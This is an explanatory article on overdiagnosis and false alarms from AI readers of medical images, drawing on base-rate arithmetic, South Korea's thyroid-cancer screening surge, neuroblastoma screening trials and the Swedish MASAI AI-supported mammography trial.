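# Overdiagnosis and incidental findings when AI reads medical images

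## False alarms, overdiagnosis and incidental findings: the basic ideas

Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a disease that would never have caused the patient symptoms or death. Doctors have argued for decades about overdiagnosis in cancer screening, which tests people who feel well. It is now a concern with artificial intelligence too, because hospitals and screening programmes use AI systems to search mammograms, colonoscopy video, X-rays, CT and MRI for abnormalities, and some of these systems look for diseases that nobody had in mind when ordering the scan. Such a system may find a cancer in time to cure it, but it may also lead a well person to have biopsies and operations that only do harm. Whether finding more leaves patients better off depends partly on the system's accuracy, and at least as much on who is scanned and how their disease would have developed without treatment.

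### What one flag can mean

A doctor suspects that a patient has a blood clot in the lung and orders a CT scan. The scan shows no clot, but it does show a small nodule elsewhere in the lung. *First do no harm in responding to incidental imaging findings* (Scott, Slavotinek and Glasziou, 2024) starts from a similar scan. At one hospital it cites, such scans showed an unrelated nodule or enlarged lymph gland in one patient in four, and a clot in only one in ten. If an AI system marks the nodule, that mark is a flag, a signal that the image deserves attention. The nodule itself is an incidental finding, an abnormality seen on a test done for another reason. Doctors also call an incidental finding an incidentaloma when it is a lump or lesion.

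The nodule may be a scar, in which case the flag is a false alarm because the patient does not have the disease. According to Scott and colleagues, at least 85% of such nodules turn out to be benign. The nodule may instead be an indolent cancer, which grows so slowly, if at all, that it would never harm the patient. Finding it is overdiagnosis, because the pathologist is right to call it cancer but the patient does not benefit from knowing. Or the nodule may be a dangerous cancer that a surgeon can still remove, in which case the flag may save the patient's life.

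On the day of the scan, nobody can reliably separate these cases. After a false alarm, the patient usually has repeat scans and perhaps a needle biopsy, then learns that nothing was wrong. An overdiagnosed patient never learns that the cancer was harmless. The biopsy shows cancer, a surgeon removes part of the lung, and the patient stays well for years and reasonably credits the operation. Either way, the flag sets off a cascade, the chain of further tests, procedures and treatments that follows from one finding, and each step carries its own risks.

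Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, note that discussions of breast screening often confuse false alarms with overdiagnosis. The confusion matters for AI because a more accurate reader produces fewer false alarms but not fewer overdiagnoses. An overdiagnosed patient does have the disease, and a perfect cancer detector would find every harmless cancer along with the lethal ones.

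### From image to score to flag

Most AI readers are neural networks, programs with a very large number of internal settings that developers adjust automatically using large collections of example images. Given a new scan, the network uses many layers of arithmetic to turn pixel brightness into measurements of shape and texture, then combines those measurements into a score that rises with the likelihood of disease. Someone has to choose a reporting threshold, the score above which the system flags a finding.

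That choice trades one kind of error for another. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 10 are from people with cancer. At a strict threshold, the system flags 6 of the 10 people with cancer and 20 of the 990 healthy people, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 98%. At a lower threshold, the same network flags 9 of the 10 people with cancer and about 150 healthy people, so sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 85%. The lower threshold finds three more cancers but causes about 130 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to those 130 people and on how many of the three cancers were dangerous.

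Adding a more sensitive test to a screening programme can find more cancers, but it also causes more false alarms. Wang and colleagues describe a Japanese trial in which adding ultrasound to mammography raised the number of cancers found from about 3 to 5 per 1,000 women. It also added 37 false-positive recals (in which a screened person is called back for further tests) and 27 biopsies per 1,000 women. For women with extremely dense breasts, adding MRI roughly halved the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening test and before the next one is due, from about 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 screens. About 80 per 1,000 MRI scans gave false positives. A fall in interval cancers is stronger evidence of benefit than a rise in the number of cancers found, because interval cancers by definition come to light without screening.

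### Base rates and a smartwatch alert

A flagged patient wants to know how likely the disease is now. Neither sensitivity nor specificity answers that. The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it depends on the base rate, the share of the people tested who have it. Bayes' rule connects them:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

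The top line counts the sick people whom the test flags. The bottom line adds the healthy people whom it also flags.

Apple's hypertension alert is a useful example because Apple and the regulators have published its error rates, although it reads a pulse signal rather than an image. The watch shines light into the skin and records how blood volume changes with each heartbeat. According to Apple's validation paper (Apple, 2025), it takes a 60-second sample about every two hours while the wearer sits still. A deep-learning model, trained without any blood pressure data, reduces each sample to a set of features, and simpler models turn the features into a risk score. The software averages the scores over 30 days and compares the average with a threshold. Apple set the threshold to favour specificity, accepting many missed cases to keep false alarms down. The study's preset targets were at least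 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity, according to a report by Japan's device regulator, the PMDA.

Apple validated the alert against a month of twice-daily arm-cuff readings in 1,863 people with no earlier diagnosis. The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people who had hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%, and gave no alert to 1,179 of the 1,278 who did not, a specificity of 92.3%. The US FDA (2025) cleared the feature in September 2025 based on these figures.

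The chance that an alert is right depends on how common undiagnosed hypertension is in the wearer's age group. Jordana Cohen and colleagues calculated this chance for different groups of Americans in a *JAMA* research letter, which Lin (2026) summarises for family doctors in *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*. They took the base rates from a national health survey, using 3,983 participants who represent 127 million adults, according to ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*. Among eligible adults under 30, about 14% have hypertension without knowing it. In a group of 1,000, the watch alerts 58 of the 140 people who have the condition and 66 of the 860 who don't, so 47% of alerts are right. Among people aged 60 and over, the base rate is 45%, so a group of 1,000 gets 185 correct alerts and 42 false ones, and 81% of alerts are right.

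University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026), a summary from the senior author's institution, adds two groups whose base rates fall in between. The percentages come from Cohen and colleagues, and the counts per 1,000 people in the table follow from the formula.

| Group | Base rate | Correct alerts per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Chance of hypertension after an alert | Chance after no alert |
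|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 58 | 66 | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 99 | 59 | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 148 | 49 | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 185 | 42 | 81% | 34% |

An alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 5.35 (41.2% divided by 7.7%) in every group, but the starting odds differ between groups. The absence of an alert reduces the odds only modestly, multiplying them by 0.64. An older person who gets no alert still has about a one in three chance of having hypertension.

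Cohen and colleagues' figures assume the same sensitivity and specificity for everybody, whereas Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60. These two differences have opposite effects on how likely a young person's alert is to be correct, so 47% is only a fair estimate. Of the 99 people whom the watch alerted wrongly in Apple's study, 53 had blood pressure that was above normal but below the cut-off for hypertension. Many diseases have no sharp boundary, so some false alarms result from where doctors set the cut-off.

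When a disease is rare, even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. In its clearance document, the FDA compares the watch with Viz HCM, an AI program that reads electrocardiograms for signs of a thickened heart muscle. Viz HCM has a higher sensitivity (68.4%) and specificity (99.1%) than the watch, but only about 2 people in 1,000 have the disease. If 100,000 people are tested, the program correctly flags about 137, along with roughly 900 who are healthy. Its positive predictive value is 13.7%, compared with 70.9% for the watch in Apple's study, where 31.4% of participants had hypertension. Most cancers are closer in prevalence to the heart disease than to hypertension, so an AI system that looks for cancer can have a specificity of 99% and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

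### How survival can rise while nobody lives longer

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flag is a false alarm, but not whether a correct flag helps the patient. Survival after diagnosis, the most familiar statistic for judging that benefit, is systematically misleading.

Part of the problem is lead time, the time by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?*, give an example. A group of patients learn from their symptoms at 67 that they have cancer, and all die at 70. Five-year survival is 0%, because nobody lives five years past diagnosis. If screening had found all their cancers at 60, they would have known seven years earlier and still died at 70, but five-year survival would be 100% because they all lived ten years after diagnosis.

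Length bias is the tendency of screening to detect slow disease more often than fast disease, because slow disease stays visible for longer. Davenport (2023), in *Incidental Findings and Low-Value Care*, compares two 1.5-centimetre growths in the pancreas. One is a type of cyst that hardly changes, and a scan could show it at any time in the 20 years from age 50 to 69. The other is an aggressive cancer that is visible and still operable for less than a year. If 100 people develop each growth, and each person has one scan at a random time in those 20 years, the scans will show all 100 cysts and at most about 5 of the cancers.

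Overdiagnosis is the extreme form of length bias, in which the disease never causes symptoms. In another example from Wegwarth and colleagues, 1,000 people learn without screening that they have a progressive cancer, and 400 are alive five years later, a survival rate of 40%. Screening adds 2,000 people with cancers that would never have progressed, all of whom are alive after five years. Survival rises to 2,400 out of 3,000, or 80%, even though the same 600 people have died.

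Counting deaths across everyone in a study, diagnosed or not, avoids both distortions. For that reason, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers*, a guide to screening statistics, the only proof that a screening test reduces cancer deaths is a randomised trial in which fewer people die of the cancer in the group assigned to screening. Real benefits look small on this measure. In the US National Lung Screening Trial, CT scans of heavy smokers cut lung cancer deaths from 1.7% to 1.3% over about seven years, compared with chest X-rays. Preventing four deaths per 1,000 people is still a greater benefit than raising survival from 0% to 100% without preventing any.

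Doctors often mistake higher survival rates and extra detected cancers for proof that screening saves lives. When Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed 412 US primary care physicians about two hypothetical tests, 69% said they would definitely recommend the one that raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, but only 23% said the same of the one that cut deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000. In the same survey, 47% thought that finding more cancers in screened people proves that screening saves lives. This belief is a problem when evaluating AI readers, because researchers can count extra cancers within months, while a difference in deaths takes years to appear.

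### Estimating overdiagnosis from groups

*Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes*, a paper on breast screening in Slovenia, defines overdiagnosis as occurring when the lead time is longer than the patient's remaining life. On this definition, overdiagnosis depends on the patient as well as the tumour. A cancer that would cause symptoms in twelve years is a threat to a woman of 55, but finding it in a woman of 90 is very probably overdiagnosis.

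Nobody can tell whether an individual treated patient was overdiagnosed. Lead time runs from detection to the day symptoms would have appeared, and nobody can observe that day once treatment has removed the tumour. Doctors can confirm overdiagnosis only when a patient goes untreated, never has symptoms and dies of something else, which is too late to help that patient.

Researchers therefore compare screened and unscreened groups. In a randomised trial, the screened group collects more diagnoses while screening is under way, partly because of lead time and partly because of overdiagnosis. After screening stops, the unscreened group starts to catch up, as cancers that screening would have found earlier begin to cause symptoms. Researchers estimate overdiagnosis from any excess that remains once the lead time has passed. *Estimation of overdiagnosis using short-term trends and lead time estimates*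 points out that, ideally, the control group would never be screened and researchers would follow everyone until death. In practice, researchers can't wait that long, and some people in control groups get screened.

Estimates of overdiagnosis depend heavily on how long researchers follow participants. Early results from the National Lung Screening Trial showed 13% more lung cancers in the CT group than in the X-ray group. *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program?* quotes an analysis of the trial that put overdiagnosis at 16–23%, but warns that the two groups may need 10 to 15 years to even out. After a median of 11.3 years, the oncology news site Medicine Matters reported, the counts were 1,701 in the CT group and 1,681 in the X-ray group, a gap of 1%. The estimate of overdiagnosis fell to 3%, according to *Considering lead-time bias in evaluating the effectiveness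 of lung cancer screening*. However, if chest X-ray screening also overdiagnoses some cancers, comparing the two groups would not reveal them.

Trials that compare CT with no screening avoid that problem but are much smaller. Fernández‐Sáenz, de la Torre‐Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Screening for lung cancer*, required at least six years of follow-up after the last scan and found three such trials, with 11,273 participants. They estimate that 7% of the lung cancers found were overdiagnoses, with a confidence interval from −10% to 24%, so the data are consistent with anything from no overdiagnosis to about one case in four. Earlier estimates ranged from −4% to 67%. Some of that spread comes from differences in follow-up and some from the choice of denominator. The same pooled result can validly be expressed as 7% of the cancers found or about 0.2% of the people screened.

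Without a trial, researchers compare the number of diagnoses under screening with the number they would have expected without it, and lead time can greatly inflate the difference. Duffy and Parmar (2013), in *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, modelled a 20-year screening programme with an average lead time of 40 months and no overdiagnosis, and the model still produced a large excess of cancers. In an Italian breast screening programme, the excess was 36.2% before correction for lead time and 4.6% after it, according to *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography*. A high estimate of overdiagnosis made soon after a programme begins therefore probably includes many cancers that screening only found earlier.

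Cancer stage provides a check. If screening catches dangerous cancers early, then late-stage cancers should become rarer some years afterwards. They did not in Taiwan, where hospitals promoted CT screening to women, few of whom smoke. Diagnoses of early-stage lung cancer rose more than sixfold with no fall in late-stage disease, and *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis* concludes that virtually all of the increase was overdiagnosis. Set this beside the American trial. The scanning technology was much the same and so was the organ, but among heavy smokers CT saved lives and left little lasting excess, while among women at low risk it mostly found cancers that did not need finding. (The American trial also had careful rules about which nodules to biopsy, so the difference is not all down to the patients.)

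### Incidental findings as accidental screening

Davenport, a radiologist at the University of Michigan, argues that patients like the one with the suspected clot have been screened for lung cancer without signing up for it. By his figures, one or more incidental findings turn up in 20–40% of CT scans and in 15–30% of diagnostic scans overall.

- An incidental finding is, by definition, unrelated to the reason for the scan.
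- So, unless the patient happens to have a separate risk factor, the chance that the finding matters is only the low chance that anyone has.
- CT and MRI are very sensitive, and a sensitive test in people at low risk gives many false alarms and shows slow disease more often than fast disease.
- Incidental findings in low-risk patients should therefore turn out like the results of screening low-risk people, with plenty of overdiagnosis and an appearance of benefit.

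The second step matters most, and it is another application of Bayes' rule. Davenport makes an exception for a solid kidney mass in a patient with an inherited syndrome that causes kidney tumours, which deserves attention even if the scan was for a bowel complaint. Scott and colleagues make the same point about lungs. A dense, spiky nodule in a 58-year-old heavy smoker is probably cancer, while a faint opacity in a 30-year-old who has never smoked is probably harmless, even though both were found by accident.

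Kidney cancer is one of Davenport's main pieces of evidence. Between 1975 and 2019, US diagnoses rose from 6.8 to 15.9 per 100,000 people, mostly because scans for other complaints showed small masses, while the death rate barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.4. Among 15 million Medicare patients, each additional 1,000 people who had a CT scan of the chest or abdomen was associated with about four additional operations to remove a kidney, and 4.3% of patients who had the operation died within 90 days. None of this comes from a randomised trial, so other explanations are possible. Better treatment could in principle have offset a real rise in kidney cancer, and regions that scan more may differ in other ways. Still, if finding these small tumours had prevented many deaths, we would expect some sign of it after more than forty years.

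Davenport writes that "Odds favor incidental finding management causing harm." That claim is stronger than his evidence, since he also rightly complains that hardly anyone has compared what happens to patients whose incidental findings doctors pursue with what happens to patients whose findings they leave alone. He wants trials that make this comparison. Until they exist, he advises radiologists to follow the current guidelines and, where those leave room for doubt, to play down the finding.

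AI can greatly increase the number of incidental findings. A radiologist looking for a clot may or may not notice a lung nodule, but a hospital can run an AI system over every chest CT it takes and search each one for lung nodules, pancreatic tumours and weak bones. Searching a scan taken for one reason for signs of other diseases is called opportunistic screening. If Davenport is right, it has the same weaknesses as screening low-risk people, however well the software performs. It could also do better than chance discovery if the software takes the patient's own risk into account and the hospital considers the consequences of a flag when setting the reporting threshold. Much depends on how often the disease is indolent. Thyroid cancer is the best-documented example of a mostly indolent cancer that doctors went looking for in healthy people.

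## Thyroid cancer in South Korea after ultrasound screening spread

In 1999 the South Korean government began a national cancer screening programme. It did not cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound at the same visit for an extra $30 to $50, which patients paid themselves. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014) described the result in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*. By 2011 doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at about 15 times the 1993 rate, while the death rate had stayed flat. Nearly all the new cases were papillary cancer, the most common type, which usually grows slowly.

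Welch explained the economics of screening in The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*. Clinics already owned ultrasound machines, the public had heard for years that early detection saves lives, and every nodule led to more paid work. Women often had their thyroid scanned along with breast screening, according to *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer*.

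### Diagnoses, operations and deaths

*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) counted adult cases from 2006 to 2015 using national insurance and death records. About 93% of the patients had surgery.

| Year | New diagnoses | Patients with surgical complications | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
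| 2006 | 15,943 | 3,043 | 322 |
| 2009 | 32,480 | 5,654 | 342 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 6,937 | 358 |
| 2013 | 42,818 | 7,694 | 379 |
| 2014 | 31,923 | 6,610 | 339 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 4,294 | 331 |

Most patients who have their thyroid removed need hormone tablets for life. Surgeons can also damage the parathyroid glands, which sit behind the thyroid and control calcium in the blood, or the nerves to the vocal cords. Ahn, Kim and Welch cite insurance claims for more than 15,000 Koreans who had the operation, of whom 11% had underactive parathyroid glands afterwards and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Kang and colleagues counted patients who sought treatment for either problem between one month and one year after surgery, which leaves out problems that cleared up within weeks. Their yearly figures for the ten years add up to about 55,000 patients with complications and about 3,500 deaths from the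 cancer. Some of those complications were probably mild, since a single outpatient visit was enough to count.

The number of operations grew along with the diagnoses. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports that 9,783 patients diagnosed in 1999–2001 had surgery soon after diagnosis, compared with 116,556 of those diagnosed in 2011–2013.

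### The reservoir that ultrasound reached

Park, Oh and colleagues reviewed the medical records of 5,796 patients diagnosed in 1999, 2005 or 2008 for *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (2016). Tumours smaller than 20 mm accounted for 94% of the rise in diagnoses, and the median tumour size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm. According to the records, screening found 15% of the cancers in 1999 and 56% in 2008. But the tumours recorded as found because of symptoms also had a median size of only 9 mm by 2008. Patients can rarely feel a lump that small, so ultrasound probably found many of those too.

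When pathologists examine the thyroids of people who died of other causes, they often find papillary cancer that nobody had known about, which could explain where so many small cancers came from. *Evaluation of Gender Inequity in Thyroid Cancer Diagnosis* collects such autopsy studies, including one from 1975 that found hidden cancers in 21% of men and 29% of women in the United States, and 27% of men and 30% of women in Japan, but only about 5% of men in Canada and Colombia. *Iodine intake as a risk factor for thyroid cancer* also reports rates of about 5% in two areas of Hungary, and adds that nearly all these hidden cancers are tiny papillary ones. Differences in how pathologists slice and examine the gland may explain some of the variation.

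If the low figure of 5% held for Korean adults, 5,000 of every 100,000 would have a papillary thyroid cancer. About 1 per 100,000 died of thyroid cancer each year. In 2012, the peak year, doctors diagnosed 115 per 100,000. At that rate, finding all 5,000 cancers would have taken more than 40 years. Ultrasound would miss the smallest tumours, so fewer are detectable, though new ones also form. A more sensitive search of such a population almost always finds more cancers, and hardly any of the extra ones are lethal.

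Park and colleagues found that about 62% of the increase consisted of cancers that had reached nearby lymph nodes or grown slightly beyond the thyroid. In most organs this would be alarming, but the likelier explanation here is that small papillary cancers often reach the lymph nodes without doing harm. If surgeons had instead been curing dangerous disease, equally dangerous cancers must have gone undiagnosed in the 1990s and killed people, unless the disease became much more common just as ultrasound spread. Park and colleagues found no cause for such a rise. The only confirmed risk factor is ionising radiation, and they could identify no new source of it apart from medical scans and treatments.

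### After the 2014 warning

In 2014 a group of Korean doctors publicly urged people without symptoms to stop having thyroid ultrasound. Thyroid operations fell by 35% within a year (Ahn and Welch, 2015, *South Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"*). Thyroid cancer diagnoses fell by 41% between 2013 and 2015.

Oh and colleagues doubt that the warning started the decline, because diagnoses had peaked in 2012. They point to earlier guidelines, including a Korean one from 2010 that advised against needle biopsy of most nodules under 5 mm. The survey data in Kang and colleagues' paper fit this account. The share of adults who reported a thyroid screen in the previous two years rose from 17.4% in mid-2012 to 18.7% in mid-2014, so the first dip in diagnoses cannot have come from less scanning. Fewer biopsies of small nodules are a plausible reason. But diagnoses fell by only 3% in 2013, then by 25%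 in 2014 and 21% in 2015, and it is hard to see what besides the warning could have caused such a steep drop.

Oh and colleagues also suggest that screening may have begun to run out of undiagnosed cancers to find. That could be true of people who had a scan every year, but it seems unlikely for the whole country, because fewer than 1% of adults were diagnosed with thyroid cancer from 2006 to 2015.

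Treatment also became less aggressive. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, found that 7.9% of patients diagnosed in 2012 had no thyroid operation, compared with 14.9% of those diagnosed in 2018. By 2018, more than half of the operations removed only part of the gland, which lowers the risk of damage to the parathyroids and often means the patient doesn't need thyroid hormone tablets.

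After falling, the rate of diagnosis has climbed by 5.6% a year since 2016, according to *Cancer Statistics in Korea* (Park, Jung and colleagues), and thyroid cancer has again been the country's most frequently diagnosed cancer since 2019. The paper reports 33,914 new cases and 404 deaths in 2022. *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types* (Jung and Jung, 2026) gives the latest figure, 35,440 cases in 2023, about ten times as many as in 1999. The number of deaths has risen too, probably because the population is ageing, since the age-adjusted death rate kept falling.

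Official five-year survival for thyroid cancer is now 100.2%, fnnews (2026) reported. The figure is relative to people of the same age and sex in the general population, so patients are very slightly more likely than average to survive five years. This is because people who pay for optional scans tend to be healthier and better off to begin with, and most of their cancers would never have killed them.

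Kim and colleagues found that among patients diagnosed in 2013, 0.76 per 1,000 died of thyroid cancer per year of follow-up, compared with 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. They ask whether doctors have begun to overlook dangerous cancers. Much of the increase would be expected if doctors simply stopped diagnosing harmless ones, since the same number of deaths would be divided among fewer patients. Shorter follow-up probably accounts for some of the rest. The study ended in 2019, so it covered only the first year or two after diagnosis for the 2018 patients, when people whose cancer was already advanced at diagnosis tend to die. Missed cancers could still explain part of the increase, but Kim and colleagues had no data on tumour stage that could settle the question.

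### Whether the trends could mislead

*Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review, notes that randomised trials have not shown that thyroid screening works. The Korean case therefore rests on comparing one period with another, and the death rate varied somewhat more than the usual summary suggests. Choi, Kim and colleagues tracked it over 35 years in *Long-Term Changes in the Mortality Rates of Thyroid Cancer in Korea*. The age-adjusted rate rose from 0.19 per 100,000 in 1985 to 0.77 in 2002, then fell to 0.36 in 2020. A defender of screening could say that ultrasound spread after 1999 and the death rate began to fall a few years later.

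Thyroid cancer deaths in South Korea began falling around 2003, too soon for screening to explain it. Diagnoses were still a small fraction of their later number. Choi and colleagues cite research in which deaths from papillary cancer peaked around 10 and 20 years after surgery, so lives saved by scans in 2000 should mostly show up after 2010. Better treatment could explain the fall, and thyroid cancer deaths have also declined over the long run in most other countries. Deaths kept falling after 2014, but this does not yet prove that cutting back on screening was safe, because the same delay means any harm might not appear until the late 2020s or the 2030s.

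Kang and colleagues compared rich and poor Koreans as a partial substitute for a control group. In the survey covering mid-2012 to mid-2014, 26% of the richest fifth had had a recent thyroid screen, against 12% of the poorest fifth. In 2012, the richest fifth had 148 thyroid cancer diagnoses per 100,000 people, against 85 in the poorest fifth. Death rates from thyroid cancer were highest among the poorest. The rich also had lower death rates from lung cancer and stroke, which a thyroid scan cannot prevent, so their lower death rate from thyroid cancer is weak evidence that screening protected them. Lung cancer and stroke were also less common among the rich, whereas thyroid cancer was apparently more common. The simplest explanation is that the extra diagnoses came from the extra scans.

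### Neuroblastoma screening, with control groups

Researchers had already seen the same pattern in neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, where they could compare screened children with unscreened children of the same generation. Neuroblastoma grows from immature nerve cells, and most of the tumours release substances that a urine test can detect. Japan began testing six-month-old babies nationwide in the mid-1980s. Doctors found many more cases in infants, and nearly all of those infants survived, so the programme looked successful.

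Quebec offered neuroblastoma screening at three weeks and six months to all of the roughly 477,000 children born there between 1989 and 1994. Woods and colleagues reported in 2002 that these children were no less likely to die of neuroblastoma than children in parts of Canada and the United States without screening, although the number of diagnoses had roughly doubled. In Germany, six states offered screening at about one year of age, and almost 1.5 million children took part. Schilling and colleagues compared them in 2002 with 2.1 million children in the other states. Deaths were 1.3 per 100,000 in the screened group and 1.2 in the control group. The most advanced form of the disease was about equally common in both, at 3.7 and 3.8 per 100,000. Screening therefore had not caught the dangerous tumours early, and Schilling and colleagues estimated that it had overdiagnosed about 7 children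 in every 100,000.

Many neuroblastomas in babies shrink and disappear without treatment, while the lethal ones usually grow fast and often appear after the age of screening. A urine test in infancy therefore mostly catches tumours that would have gone away, and some of those babies had surgery or chemotherapy they did not need. Japan's health ministry suspended its screening programme in 2004 after an expert panel considered the results from Quebec and Germany.

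In 2008, however, Hiyama and colleagues reported that Japanese children born in the screening years had died of neuroblastoma less often than those born before. Treatment improved over the same period, and a comparison between generations cannot easily separate its effect from that of screening. The Korean data have the same weakness. The infant studies show that diagnoses with excellent survival can rise without any reduction in deaths, even when researchers have a proper control group, though this does not prove anything about thyroid cancer.

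### AI readers of thyroid ultrasound

Most AI systems for thyroid ultrasound estimate how likely it is that a nodule already found by a doctor is cancer, which could spare patients some biopsies. Peng and colleagues (2021) tested one such system, ThyNet, on past cases from Chinese hospitals. In their simulation, radiologists following the usual guideline would have sent 61.9% of nodules for needle biopsy. With ThyNet's help, they would have sent 35.2% and missed slightly fewer cancers. The simulation did not measure how many patients had surgery or were harmed.

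AI software can reduce the share of nodules that doctors biopsy and still increase the total number of biopsies if it also helps clinics find more nodules. Suppose doctors scan 1,000 people, find 300 nodules and biopsy 20% of them, for a total of 60 biopsies. If a detection system raises the count to 500 nodules and a classifier cuts the biopsy rate to 14%, the total rises to 70. A study that starts from known nodules cannot detect this increase. A trial could do so by randomly assigning clinics or patients to scanning with or without AI, then counting biopsies and operations per person scanned.

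Greater accuracy would not have prevented overdiagnosis in Korea, because the 8 mm tumours really were cancer. Kim and colleagues hope for an AI algorithm or a molecular test that identifies the patients whose disease is likely to progress. To build one, developers need to know how small cancers behave without surgery. This can't be known for most of the Korean patients, because surgeons removed their tumours.

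## AI-supported mammography and the extra cancers it finds

The case for breast screening is stronger than the case for thyroid screening because randomised trials have shown that breast screening prevents deaths. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from a European expert panel, cites an international estimate that women aged 50 to 69 who are invited to mammography are on average 23% less likely to die of breast cancer. Mammography also overdiagnoses some women, so an AI system that helps radiologists find more cancers on the same images could save more lives, overdiagnose more women, or both. The best evidence on this question comes from a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women.

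### The earlier detection software

An earlier kind of detection software, computer-aided detection (CAD), spread through US clinics from the late 1990s. It marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved CAD and Medicare paid for it after early reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a specially prepared set of scans. Christoph Lee, a radiologist at the University of Washington, explains in UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* that the weakness of such studies is their high share of cancers. A set of 240 scans might include 100 cancers, whereas in real screening about 5 women in 1,000 have one.

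If the software makes radiologists recall an extra 2% of healthy women, that adds 3 false alarms alongside the 100 cancers in the prepared set, which hardly matters. The same increase in real screening adds 20 false alarms for every 5 cancers.

Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 that US clinics using computer-aided detection (CAD) recalled and biopsied more healthy women without clearly finding more cancers. Lehman and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from CAD in a larger comparison in 2015. In 2016, more than 92% of US imaging facilities still used it.

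### How the Swedish trial used the AI score

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which ran within Sweden's national screening programme at four sites in the southwest. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual European practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Most of the women were between 40 and 74.

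In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many people read it:

- With a score of 1 to 9, one radiologist read the mammogram.
- With a score of 10, two radiologists read it.
- For roughly the top 1% of scores, the radiologists also had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

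The developer had calibrated the system so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score, but only 7.2% of those in the trial got a 10. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also circled suspicious areas. The radiologists were supposed to read the images before switching on the circles, but they could see the score from the start. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists slower to recall women with low scores, among whom cancer is rare, and to make them look harder at mammograms that scored 10. The radiologists still overruled the system often, recalling only 39% of women in the top band.

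Radiologists found 338 cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among the 52,872 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. They recalled 1,110 women with AI support and 1,027 without it. The AI group had 83 more recalls but also 76 more cancers, so the number of false alarms barely changed (772 against 765). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support. This is an improvement on older computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which produced too many false alarms.

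The effect seems to have grown during the trial. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. That was an increase of about 20%, compared with 29% for the whole trial, so the increase among the last quarter of women must have been well above 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the system and came to trust it more. Chance may also have contributed.

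### Weighing 76 cancers against 11

If AI support catches a dangerous, fast-growing cancer at screening, that cancer can't turn up as an interval cancer a year later. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore made the interval cancer rate the trial's main outcome. Over about two years, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group (about 93 women).

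The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening and about 11 fewer afterwards. In total, 420 women in the AI group were diagnosed with breast cancer, compared with 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of growing cancers, so the 65 extra diagnoses need an explanation. Some are probably early diagnoses of cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening or later. Some may be overdiagnoses. The AI group may also have included more women with cancer by chance. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty, but it could easily explain part of the gap, since the 95% range runs from about 10 to 120 extra diagnoses.

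The fall in interval cancers is much less certain than the rise in detection. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. This is good evidence that a screening programme can drop the second reader for most mammograms without letting many more cancers through, but weak evidence that AI support prevents interval cancers. Some commentators have claimed more than the data support, including Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona and called the 12% reduction clinically relevant in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) reports that Gommers and colleagues acknowledge the trial was too small to show superiority on this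 outcome.

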